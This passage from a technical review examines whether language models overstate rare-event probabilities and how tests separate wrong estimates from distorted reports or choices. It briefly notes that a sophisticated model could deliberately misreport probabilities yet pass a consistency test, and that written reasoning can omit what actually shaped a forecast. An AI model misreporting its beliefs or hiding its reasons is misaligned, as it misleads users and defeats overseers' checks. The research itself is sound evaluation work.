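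This is almost exactly the error in the report's opening case, and it comes from sensible caution, since someone who has seen ten cases and no disasters has no grounds for saying 0%. The distortion also depends on whether a researcher groups the answers by the true chance or by the estimate. Events with a 1% chance get an average estimate of 5.5%, but if the allowance β matches the real distribution of chances, events estimated at 4.5% happen 4.5% of the time. A model that worked this way could overstate the chances of the rarest events and still have a calibration slope of 1.

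The theory also predicts that the probabilities given to an event and its complement should add up to 100% on average, because the upward pull on one offsets the downward pull on the other. When the possibilities are divided into three or more outcomes, the total should exceed 100%. With the same N and β, three outcomes would total 104.5% and ten would total 136%. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described both patterns in people's judgments in 1994.

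Yuan and colleagues provide the numbers for a check on GPT-5.1, although they did not set out to test this theory. They had another model write the complement of each question and, for 369 questions, further outcomes that completed a set in which exactly one had to happen. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The paper gives only the average squared distance of the sums from 1, which was 0.2237 for the larger sets. But in a side experiment the authors multiplied every forecast by about 0.951, and the figure fell to 0.1787. If S is the sum for a set, then

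average of (S − 1)² = 0.2237

average of (0.951 × S − 1)² = 0.1787

Solving these two equations for the average of S and the average of S² gives an average sum of about 128%. The same calculation for complementary pairs gives about 103%.

So GPT-5.1 shows the pattern that the sampling theory predicts. A general bias toward "yes" can't explain this, because the pairs suggest a bias of about 1.5 points per question, and a set would need almost 20 outcomes for that to add up to the 28-point excess. This is the best sign in these studies that a recent model gives less likely outcomes too much probability. It doesn't show that the error is at the extremes, because the model could also reach a sum of 128% by giving 40% to outcomes whose correct probability is 30%.

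Recent models follow some of the simpler rules. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested five models for the conjunction error, in which two events together get a higher probability than one of them alone. The models made this error on at most 10% of items. But they failed between 27% and 47% of checks in which the evidence for an outcome grew step by step and its probability should have moved steadily in one direction. Neither test uses Zhu and Griffiths's identities, so the results show only that human-like incoherence has faded in some respects and persisted in others.

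### A lean toward the outcome in the question

The main experiment in OptimismBench concerns tilt, an error that affects all probabilities in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, startups and health. They asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. Their measure, called Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

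in percentage points. Fourteen models had positive values, from 4.2 to 16.6, and the authors call these models optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7 and count as pessimistic.

These labels are doubtful, because the formula only adds the two answers and subtracts 100. Suppose a startup has an even chance of success, and a model gives 80% for success and 20% for failure. Its answers are very optimistic, but its Skew is zero. A model that gives 60% for both has a Skew of 20, although it overstated failure as much as success. The paper's opening example, a startup given a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which is labelled pessimism.

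The measure does capture a tendency to overstate whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, gave average probabilities of about 57% for success and 56% for failure, which total more than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call this joint inflation. It is more like the tendency of Kalshi traders to bet too much on "yes" than like human optimism. Cho and Koshiyama did not test people on the same scenarios, so the size of the effect in models can't be compared with its size in people.

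Yang and colleagues found signs of the same bias toward "yes" in forecasts of real events. They asked five models for the chance of "yes" and the chance of "no" on 100 events, subtracted the chance of "no" from 100%, and averaged the result with the chance of "yes". This improved calibration for four of the five models. They interpreted the improvement as evidence of overconfidence in "yes", but averaging two answers also reduces noise, which could improve calibration by itself.

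The lean disappeared in 15 further items that stated the relevant rate, for example that a program accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated rate exactly. The models can therefore copy a probability accurately. The next section takes up the harder question of whether they can report one that they have worked out themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven open models before and after post-training:

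| Models | Pairs | Change in Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | Down in all five, by 5.6 to 16.2 points |
| Llama | 4 | Up in all four, by 15.2 to 40.9 points |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 1 | Up by 53.5 points |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 1 | Down by 2.8 points |

Post-training evidently can change this lean a great deal, and the direction differs between developers. It doesn't always bring the sum closer to 100, as the smallest Qwen model's lean went from −12.4 to −21.4. Some of the comparisons are less reliable because models without post-training often don't answer in a usable form. Before post-training, only about 11% of the Mistral model's answers were readable, and about 60% for the two largest Llama models.

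None of this concerns rare events, since the scenarios were designed to have reasonable answers between 20% and 80%. Applying the results to more extreme probabilities requires an assumption about how the error changes with probability. A sum of 110% means an excess of about 5 percentage points on each question. If the excess is 5 points at every probability, a 1% event would be given 6%, which is a serious error. If the excess is instead constant in log-odds, the same event would be given only 1.2%, which is a negligible error.

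### Confidence in the model's own answers

Models usually err toward overconfidence when they rate answers they have given. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

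Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model with no information about the answer should give each option a probability of 25%. The chat version of Qwen3-4B, a small model, had an expected calibration error of 0.65. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was about 90%, and its probabilities for a question's four options would add up to about 360% on average instead of 100%.

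Post-training raised the average calibration error of the six models' stated percentages from 0.39 to 0.61 in the chat versions. This conflicts with the earlier finding, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, that training on human ratings improves the calibration of stated probabilities.

The authors then showed the models the same answers as if a user had suggested them. The models' stated confidence fell by 18 points on average. The drop ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Llama model to 35 points for Qwen3-30B. The authors call this an ownership bias.

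The experiment exaggerates the problem users would normally meet, because for every right answer it attributes three wrong ones to the model, including many the model would never have chosen. When Michael and colleagues let models choose their own answers, confidence exceeded accuracy by only nine points.

At the top of the scale, this error is the opposite of the favorite-longshot bias. It also means that the order of questions could change the result of a forecasting test. If a tester first asks whether an event will happen and then asks how sure the model is, the model is rating its own answer, and ownership bias could turn a reasonable 3% into 1%. Asking directly for the probability of the event avoids this, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test either kind of forecast.

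### The bins nearest 0 and 1

Yang and colleagues come closest to showing forecasts of rare events separately. They plot stated probabilities against outcomes in ten bins for their best-calibrated and worst-calibrated models. They report that the best, o3, which had a calibration error of 0.030, did much better than the worst in the 0–10% and 90–100% bins, where o3's predictions almost always came true.

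That is good forecasting but weak evidence of calibration. A model that gave 5% to every event with a 1% chance would also be right 99% of the time when it leaned toward "no". The models also saw market prices, which may explain some of their accuracy.

Some results in the same study suggest that models avoid probabilities near 100%. For markets that resolved "yes", most models gave lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100%, even when the market price was almost a dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave higher probabilities than the market at around 50% to 60%, but it also gave lower ones near 100%.

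The comparison leaves out every market that resolved "no", so it cannot distinguish a moderate model from one that leans toward "no". Both should give winning outcomes lower probabilities than the market does, but the moderate model should give losing outcomes higher probabilities than the market, while the other should give them lower ones. Selecting winners also favors whichever forecaster has more information. Even a perfectly calibrated model should give eventual winners lower probabilities than the market does if it knows less than the market.

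The table compares each finding with the favorite-longshot bias and gives its coverage of the tails.

| Finding | Shape | Evidence below 5% or above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues: √3 improves averages of ten o3 forecasts | Favorite-longshot | One example, at 97%; the gains came mostly from 20–40% and 60–80% |
| Yuan and colleagues: √3 worsens single GPT-5.1 forecasts | Not established; counts against a strong favorite-longshot bias | No separate scores |
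| Yuan and colleagues: sets of three or more outcomes total about 128% | Fits favorite-longshot for less likely outcomes | No separate figures |
| Li and colleagues: shared hedging toward the base rate | Neither | No separate figures |
| Nel: overconfidence on Kalshi questions | Opposite | None in the summary by Li and colleagues |
| Zhu and Griffiths: human-like incoherence | Sampling theory predicts overstated rare events, but not necessarily a slope above 1 | The identities don't measure errors at a known chance |
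| Cho and Koshiyama: answers about success and failure total more than 100% in 14 of 16 models | Neither; a lean toward the named outcome | None; scenarios designed for 20–80% |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: overconfidence in own answers | Opposite | Bins ten points wide |
| Yang and colleagues: o3 almost always right in the outer bins | Can't be determined | Bins ten points wide |
| Yang and colleagues: models below the market on eventual winners | Possibly favorite-longshot | Includes prices near 100%, but no losing outcomes |

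## Testing whether the fault lies in the estimate, the report or the choice

A language model has no money at stake when it states a probability, so it has no reason to overpay for the chance of a large win. But if it gives 5% to events with a 1% chance, it is still unclear whether its internal estimate is wrong or the estimate is right and the stated number is wrong. If the model also makes decisions, it may estimate and report a risk correctly but act as if the risk were larger.

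Suppose a model buys insurance for a warehouse that has a 1% chance of flooding this year. The table shows how each fault would look in a model that otherwise bases its choices only on expected cost.

| Fault | Internal estimate | Stated probability | Most it would pay for $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate | 5% | 5% | $5 |
| Reporting distortion | 1% | 5% | $1 |
| Distorted choice | 1% | 1% | $5 |

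Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes can't distinguish a wrong estimate from a distorted report, because the stated probability is 5% in both cases. It also can't detect a distorted choice. Testers need other evidence, which they can get from combinations of events, decisions, internal activations and choices between gambles.

### The probability of two events together

Snowberg and Wolfers used bets on two horses to distinguish between their explanations of racetrack prices. A tester can apply the same idea to a model by asking, in separate conversations, for the probability of A, the probability of B if A happens, and the probability that both happen.

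Suppose A has a 10% chance and B has a 10% chance if A happens, so the chance of both is 1%. Suppose also that something multiplies the model's log-odds by 1/√3, or about 0.58. This is the distortion that the √3 multiplier tested by Alur and colleagues would exactly undo. It turns 10% into 22%, so the model states 22% for A and 22% for B given A, whether the fault lies in its estimates or in its reports. Only the answer for both events differs:

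distorted estimates: 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.048

distorted report: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which the model states as 0.066

If the estimates are wrong, the model multiplies two inflated numbers and reports their product, 4.8%. If only the report is wrong, the model correctly works out 1% but writes 6.6%. So a joint probability equal to the product of the probabilities it reports for the two events suggests that the estimates are wrong, and a higher one suggests that the report is.

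This difference is easy to miss because a model that rounds to multiples of 5 would write 5% in both cases. The gap is also only 0.33 in log-odds, a third of the random variation in the earlier example of a noisy model. The tester therefore needs to use many pairs of events, ask for decimals and repeat each question.

The test also assumes that the model combines its estimates of the parts to get the joint probability. If it instead treated "A and B" as a single unlikely event and misjudged that event directly, it would answer 6.6% even though the fault was in the estimate. Snowberg and Wolfers faced the same problem with bettors who treat an exacta as one gamble. The opposite misdiagnosis is possible with a reasoning model, which may write "22%" for each part in its working and then multiply those numbers. It would then answer 4.8% even if the distortion arose only when it put its estimates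 into words.

One kind of distortion defeats the test completely. If the model raises every probability to a fixed power c, then

(p × q)^c = p^c × q^c

and it makes no difference whether the distortion comes before or after the multiplication. A power of 0.66 turns 10% into 22% and 1% into 4.8%, so the joint answer is 4.8% wherever the fault lies. The tester can check for this by asking about complements. The same power turns 90% into 93%, so the answers for A and "not A" would add up to 115%, whereas the log-odds distortion gives 22% and 78%. GPT-5.1's complementary pairs averaged about 103% in the data from Yuan and colleagues, which leaves little room for a power distortion of this size.

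### Betting against inconsistent probabilities

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can construct one against a forecaster exactly when the forecaster's probabilities contradict each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured models' inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

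They showed models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked about them. They asked each question in a new conversation. In one case a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. An opponent could buy contracts on the separate ranges, sell one on the combined range and gain 1.1 cents per dollar whatever the stock did.

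A wrong estimate need not allow any such profit, because even a forecaster who is certain of an absurd outcome can be consistent. But a strong reporting distortion would lose the forecaster money. Suppose the four ranges have chances of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The 1/√3 distortion would turn these into 27%, 41%, 41% and 27%, which add up to 136%. An opponent who sold the forecaster a contract on each range at those prices, with the winning contract paying 25 cents, would collect 34 cents, pay out 25 and keep 9.

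GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost only 0.2 cents per dollar on average, so it can't have been applying anything like that distortion to its answers about stock returns. This result may not extend to rare events without a track record, because the model could count how often past returns fell in each range. Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent of the 15 models, lost 20 cents. A reporting distortion could explain that loss, but so could misjudging each estimate separately. The same ambiguity applies to the sets of outcomes to which GPT-5.1 gave probabilities totaling about 128%.

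GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent when asked about combinations of events. Asking about two stocks jointly, as well as separately, raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar. Some of that increase could come from asking more questions, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with the same number of questions. Sets in which the joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-event probabilities were still less consistent, by 0.10 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.21 cents for two days.

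When the model saw all 14 questions about one stock's next day together, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Averaging repeated answers helped much less, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The contradictions therefore come mainly from answering related questions separately, and only slightly from random noise. Adding an irrelevant remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning also made the answers less consistent.

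The study did not collect conditional probabilities, so its data can't show whether joint answers were above or below the product of their parts.

### Comparing statements with decisions

A model's decisions can show what probability it is acting on. Comparing that probability with the stated one assumes that both come from a single internal estimate. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this assumption with 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision.

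For the most capable models, one number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well, putting 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as the number inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were much less consistent, so it is less clear that they have one estimate to report or misreport.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Under the *conditional-independence test*, the decisions should not help predict who is ill once the stated probability is known. Suppose a model gives each of 100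 patients a 30% chance of having the condition and diagnoses 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, the decisions contain information that the stated 30% left out.

All 16 combinations of model setting and medical task failed, most by a small margin. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In several combinations it brought no improvement.

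This test can't detect a model that consistently distorts its estimates when it reports them, which is the error that matters most here. A model that always writes 6.6% when it estimates 1%, and 9.6% when it estimates 2%, would pass, because each written number still corresponds to one estimate. A model that only rounds could fail, because it might write 5% for estimates of both 3% and 7% but still decide differently in the two cases. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could also misreport deliberately and pass.

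Detecting a distorted scale requires decisions with a known threshold. Smolin and Wilder told models to act when the probability exceeded 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. They stated the threshold directly, expressed it through penalties for errors, or framed it as a bet. For a 5% threshold, a missed case was penalized 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, or a bet could win 19 points or lose 1. They then estimated the probability at which each model began to act. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording and were often higher when acting meant placing a bet.

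These thresholds are on a scale tied to the model's stated probabilities, so a shift has more than one explanation. A model that should act at 10%, but acts only when it states 22%, may be overstating the probability or reluctant to raise false alarms. Comparing thresholds on both sides of 50% can distinguish these explanations. The table shows the stated probability at which a model would begin to act under each fault, using the same 1/√3 distortion for reports and choices.

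| Fault | Instructed to act above 10% | Instructed to act above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate, reported and acted on consistently | 10% | 90% |
| Report pulled toward 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Choice that treats probabilities as closer to 50% | 2% | 98% |
| Choice that counts false alarms as twice as costly | 18% | 95% |

A distorted report and a dislike of false alarms both make the model appear to wait too long when the thresholds only go up to 33%, but they have opposite effects at thresholds above 50%.

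Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases from which a careful reader could work out the correct probability for a new one. The correct answers ranged from 2% to 98%. In separate conversations, they asked the models for the probability and for nine decisions. The stakes differed between decisions, so the probability above which acting was worthwhile ranged from 10% to 90%. If a model acts when this threshold is 30% but not when it is 40%, its choices imply a probability between the two.

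This method works only if the decisions have a single switch point. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5's decisions always had one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's had one in 82% to 90% of cases, and Qwen 3.6's in fewer than half of the harder cases. For GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, the revealed probabilities closely followed the stated ones. This counts against a strong reporting distortion, which would have paired a stated 22% with a revealed 10%.

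The nine-decision test doesn't settle the question for rare events. A model that estimates 1% and one that estimates 9% would make the same nine decisions, since both estimates are below the lowest threshold. To distinguish 1% from 5%, a tester needs a threshold between them, such as 2%, where a missed event is penalized 49 times as heavily as a false alarm.

### Errors of judgment and errors of decision

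Sun and colleagues also divided the loss from bad decisions into two parts. *Belief loss* is the extra expected loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the correct one. The *optimization residual* is the further loss, or gain, from doing something other than what the stated probability implies.

Suppose the correct probability is 15%, acting is worthwhile above 20%, and the model states 25%. If the model acts, the whole loss is belief loss. If it doesn't act, it decides correctly even though its stated probability is wrong, and a negative residual cancels the belief loss. A negative residual therefore suggests that the model used a better estimate to decide than the one it reported.

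In the hardest version of the task, Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning showed this pattern, with a belief loss of 0.026 and a residual of −0.010, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss. Most other models had residuals close to zero or clearly positive. Medium reasoning improved GPT-5.5's decisions more than its stated probabilities. Its residual was 0.019 without reasoning and 0.005 with it, while its belief loss was about the same (0.015 without and 0.017 with).

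A positive residual can come from a distorted report or from a poor decision. To tell which, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the decision. It reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, and did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. The errors can't come from estimating or reporting the probability, because the prompt supplied it.

Training can also separate a model's decisions from the probabilities it states. When Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, only on decisions about hail warnings, its total loss fell by 0.184 but its belief loss fell by just 0.020. They suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. In such a model, a mismatch between the decision and the stated probability would not show that the report distorts the estimate behind the decision, because the decision may not depend on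 any probability the model could report.

### What a probe of the activations can prove

Researchers with access to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can try to read an estimate directly from them. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the activations while leaving the model unchanged.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model built for forecasting, to predict whether its answers to questions about future events would be right. The best-calibrated probe they chose had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

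The calibration result doesn't show that the model had the right probability internally and misreported it, because training the probe on outcomes corrects errors of judgment as well as errors of reporting. Suppose a model internally estimates 5% for every event with a 1% chance. A probe trained on outcomes would learn to output 1% whenever it detected the activations that go with 5%. It would be well calibrated even though the model never had a correct estimate.

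A probe would be better evidence if it distinguished right from wrong answers more successfully than the stated confidence does. When one right and one wrong answer from Eternis-Forecaster were drawn at random, the right one had the higher confidence 75.6% of the time according to the probe and 75.8% of the time according to the stated confidence. The probe thus showed no sign of extra information, and a formula applied to the stated numbers might have improved calibration just as much.

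A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, gives stronger evidence of unreported information. A probe of its activations ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.1% for stated confidence. The advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. Stretching or compressing the stated numbers could not produce this gain, because it would leave their order unchanged. Still, the model does not necessarily use the information in its activations.

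To test what influenced a forecast, the researchers removed news articles from the prompt one at a time or inserted a misleading one. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated confidence in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article noticeably changed the stated confidence but not the written reasoning, and the probe's reading still moved in the right direction in 79% of them. The written reasoning can therefore omit what influenced a forecast. The results don't reveal a hidden estimate at odds with the stated confidence, since the probe's reading and the stated confidence mostly moved together.

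The forecaster's number may not come from its written reasoning, either. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, its confidence was nearly the same as with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. If o3 resembles this forecaster, its number may have been largely settled before it wrote, in the earlier example, that it was lowering a forecast to "hedge." The sentence may then be an explanation added afterwards, even though it looks like evidence of a distortion in reporting.

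The probes estimate whether the model's own answer is right, and most of the overconfidence was above 50%, so these results don't cover events with a 1% chance. To check reports of rare events, a tester could train a probe on questions where the model's stated probabilities are known to be accurate, such as card draws, and then apply it to forecasts. If the probe gave 1% where the model wrote 5%, that would suggest the error lies in the report, but only if the model represents the probabilities of card draws and of events such as coups in the same way.

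### Choices between gambles

When a prompt states the odds of a gamble, the model doesn't need to estimate or report a probability, so any distortion should arise in the choice. In 2024 Jingru Jia and colleagues measured such distortions by fitting prospect theory's utility and weighting functions to language models' choices. Later studies differ on how well the theory describes such choices.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, checked the fit of their probability-weighting curves before interpreting them. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and used Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, failed the criteria for an adequate fit. In the formula, a γ of 1 means no distortion and a γ below 1 means that small chances get too much weight. The human γ from the same set of lotteries is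 0.685.

The models' γ values ranged from 0.58 to 3.65. Taken literally, these values mean that Mistral 7B gives a 1% chance a weight of 6.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash gives it 2.3%. GPT-5-Mini, with a γ of 2.89, would treat a 1% chance as about 1 in 600,000. That model's fit met the criteria, so an acceptable fit doesn't guarantee that the curve makes sense near 0.

The curves also changed when the researchers replaced the numbers with expressions such as "highly likely", matched to the probability each model attached to them. Both the fitted weighting and the response to losses changed, although the odds were meant to be the same. A stable preference should not depend on whether the prompt uses words or numbers. The researchers had also turned reasoning off, or told the model not to calculate expected values, so the results may not describe models that are free to calculate.

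Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a large difference between the choices of reasoning and conversational models. They compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always maximizes its expected payoff. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent's, while those of conversational models had correlations below 0.5. None of the leading models, including the conversational ones, had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. The conversational models' choices also depended strongly on which option came first and on whether the prompt described gains or losses, so a weighting curve fitted to one arrangement would be a poor guide to their choices in another. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference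 between reasoning and conversational models.

The same study stated the odds in some prompts and only listed past outcomes in others, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. All the leading models moved away from maximizing their payoff when they saw only the history, conversational models far more than reasoning models. The models had to estimate the odds from the history, so wrong estimates could explain part of this change. A tester could check by also asking for the probability. If a model gives the right probability but still chooses differently than when the odds are stated, the fault is in the choice.

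Tests for other human preferences also give weak or unstable results. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated the weight nine models gave to losses relative to gains. The estimates ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. All the gambles had even odds, so the study can't measure probability weighting, but it found another gap between reports and choices. When asked how each outcome would feel on its own, most models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, but this asymmetry largely disappeared when they chose between gambles.

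### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked whether errors of choice change in the same way as errors of belief when models improve. They put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from four families, 100 times each. Six questions tested preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten tested beliefs, for example by checking whether the model neglects base rates.

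Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. If this pattern extended to rare events, more capable models would estimate probabilities better but choose more like human gamblers.

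There are good reasons not to extend it that far. Probability weighting was the only question on which all four leading models gave some answers that were neither rational nor human-like. The improvement in beliefs was also uneven. In a separate task, the large models' forecasts of the next value in a random series were almost rational, but their forecasts five steps ahead overstated how long recent values would persist, as people's do.

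The models also date from the period of GPT-4, before reasoning models became common. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that preferences no longer follow a single trend. They too found that larger models tended to be more human-like, but these models were also closer to the payoff maximizer, and reasoning training moved models much further in that direction. Telling models to act as rational investors had a smaller effect. In Bini and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions.

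### From test result to diagnosis

The diagnoses in this table assume that outcomes, or a known correct answer, have already shown that something is wrong.

| Test result | Most likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The joint probability equals the product of its parts, and complements add up to 100% | Estimates of the parts | The model multiplied numbers it had already distorted in writing |
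| The joint probability is above the product of its parts | Report | The model misjudged the combination as a single event; noise |
| Separate answers about three or more outcomes allow almost no guaranteed profit | Estimate, since a strong reporting distortion would be inconsistent | The model calculated the answers from data in the prompt |
| Decisions predict outcomes among cases with the same stated probability | Report, which leaves out information | Rounding or random variation in the report |
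| The model acts at the instructed thresholds, both low and high | Estimate | Distortions of report and choice that cancel out |
| The model begins to act at stated probabilities closer to 50% than instructed | Report | Decisions that don't use the reported estimate |
| The model begins to act at stated probabilities further from 50% than instructed | Choice | A report that is too extreme |
| The model chooses badly even when the prompt gives the probability | Choice | Misunderstood instructions |
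| A probe is better calibrated than the stated probability but ranks cases no better | Can't be determined | Training on outcomes corrects either fault |
| A probe ranks cases better than the stated probability | Report, which leaves out information | The model never uses the information that the probe found |

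## Tracing an error to human text, human labels or post-training

A model whose estimates overstate the chance of rare events may not have learned this error from people, since noise, rounding and sensible caution can all produce a pattern that resembles human error. To find the cause, researchers have to change the training, or compare models trained differently, and see whether the error changes.

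### Three designs that could show inheritance

The easiest method is to compare a model before and after post-training. If an error appears only afterwards, ordinary text can't be the whole cause. Some developers publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints for three open base models: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. One version of OLMo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping the stage in which a model imitates example answers. An error that arises in that version can't come from those examples. Cho and Koshiyama found that base models often fail to answer in a usable form, which makes the comparison difficult in practice. Showing them a few worked answers helps, but the numbers in those answers may influence the results.

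Another approach is to check whether the model's errors vary by subject and time horizon as the human source's errors do. Kalshi's prices are too moderate on politics and too extreme on weather in the last few hours of trading. A model that had learned from those prices should make both errors, whereas one that hedges in general would be too moderate about everything.

The most direct design trains copies of a model on labels distorted by a known amount. Suppose a developer multiplies the log-odds of one copy's labels by 0.6 and leaves another copy's labels alone. If the first copy then states log-odds that are 0.9 times those of the second, a quarter of the distortion has come through:

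(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

That share would help predict the effect of a natural bias. Kalshi's political prices have a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before closing, so their log-odds are about 0.55 times the correct ones. If a model inherited a quarter of that distortion, its log-odds would be about 0.89 times the correct ones and its slope about 1.13. So a developer could train on badly biased prices and get a model whose bias is hard to detect.

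Researchers have often compared models before and after post-training, mostly to study the models' confidence in their own answers. There is one rough comparison by subject, and one experiment that used distorted labels to train a small correcting model. None of these studies looks separately at stated probabilities near 0 and 1.

### Probability words and number frequencies

A model most likely learns what "unlikely" means from text. In the August 2026 study by Petridis and colleagues, models ranked probability words in the same order as people did. They gave values close to the human ones for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher values for the other expressions. The gap may be larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the average difference was only 2.1 percentage points (median 0.9), and the statistical evidence was borderline.

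Petridis and colleagues attribute the shared order to the text that models learn from. That is plausible, but the order is weak evidence of inherited errors, because anything that understands English should rank "unlikely" below "likely". The numerical values given to these words would be better evidence, and the models' values differ from people's. Either writers use these words differently from the participants in the older human studies, or something other than text affected the models' values. The experiment didn't compare the same models before and after post-training, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

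The words could still cause errors about rare events. If journalists call a coup "very unlikely" when its chance is 1%, and a model reads the phrase as 5%, the model will overstate the risk even though no person made that mistake. Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back. GPT-5.5 did best, but its answers were off by an average of 4.5 points over the whole scale.

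How often numbers appear in human text doesn't clearly predict whether a model's probabilities will be too extreme or too moderate. Ulmer and colleagues counted many 100s in newspapers, which would make a model that copied them too extreme, and many 50s in books, which would make it too moderate. Ulmer and colleagues also compared how often percentages occur in several collections of text with how often commercial models state them as confidence, and found rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.47. They did not know whether the models had trained on those texts, and people and models could both favor round numbers because these signal an approximate answer.

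Later training can also erase or reverse the influence of number frequency. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag with stated numbers of two colors, and measured the probability of each color as the next word. In all eight base models, calibration was worse when one number was much more common in text than the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. In their instruction-tuned versions, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.57.

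### Swapping the example answers

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, provide better causal evidence that the initial training matters. They trained copies of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on either the model's own set of example answers or the other model's set. They ran each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared examples, as would be expected if the biases came mainly from the initial training.

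One of the 32 was the *certainty effect*, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome compared with a probable one. Probability weighting is meant to explain this effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original tuned T5 scored 0.17 and the original tuned OLMo scored −0.13. Most of the retrained copies kept the direction associated with their base model, whichever examples they were trained on.

The models did group by base model, but only loosely. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.10, against 0.03 for grouping by examples. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so an effect of the base model isn't necessarily an effect of human text. OLMo's certainty effect was zero before tuning, so the example answers helped to bring out the bias even if they didn't determine its direction. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama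 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained. They didn't test stated probabilities of events, or training on human ratings.

Xia and colleagues report a compatible result from tracing which training examples influenced a model's stated confidence. Post-training stages generally did not change whether that confidence depended more on examples about the subject or on examples that merely resembled the request for a probability. Xia and colleagues suggest that the initial training largely determines which kind has more influence.

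### Adding human forecasts to the labels

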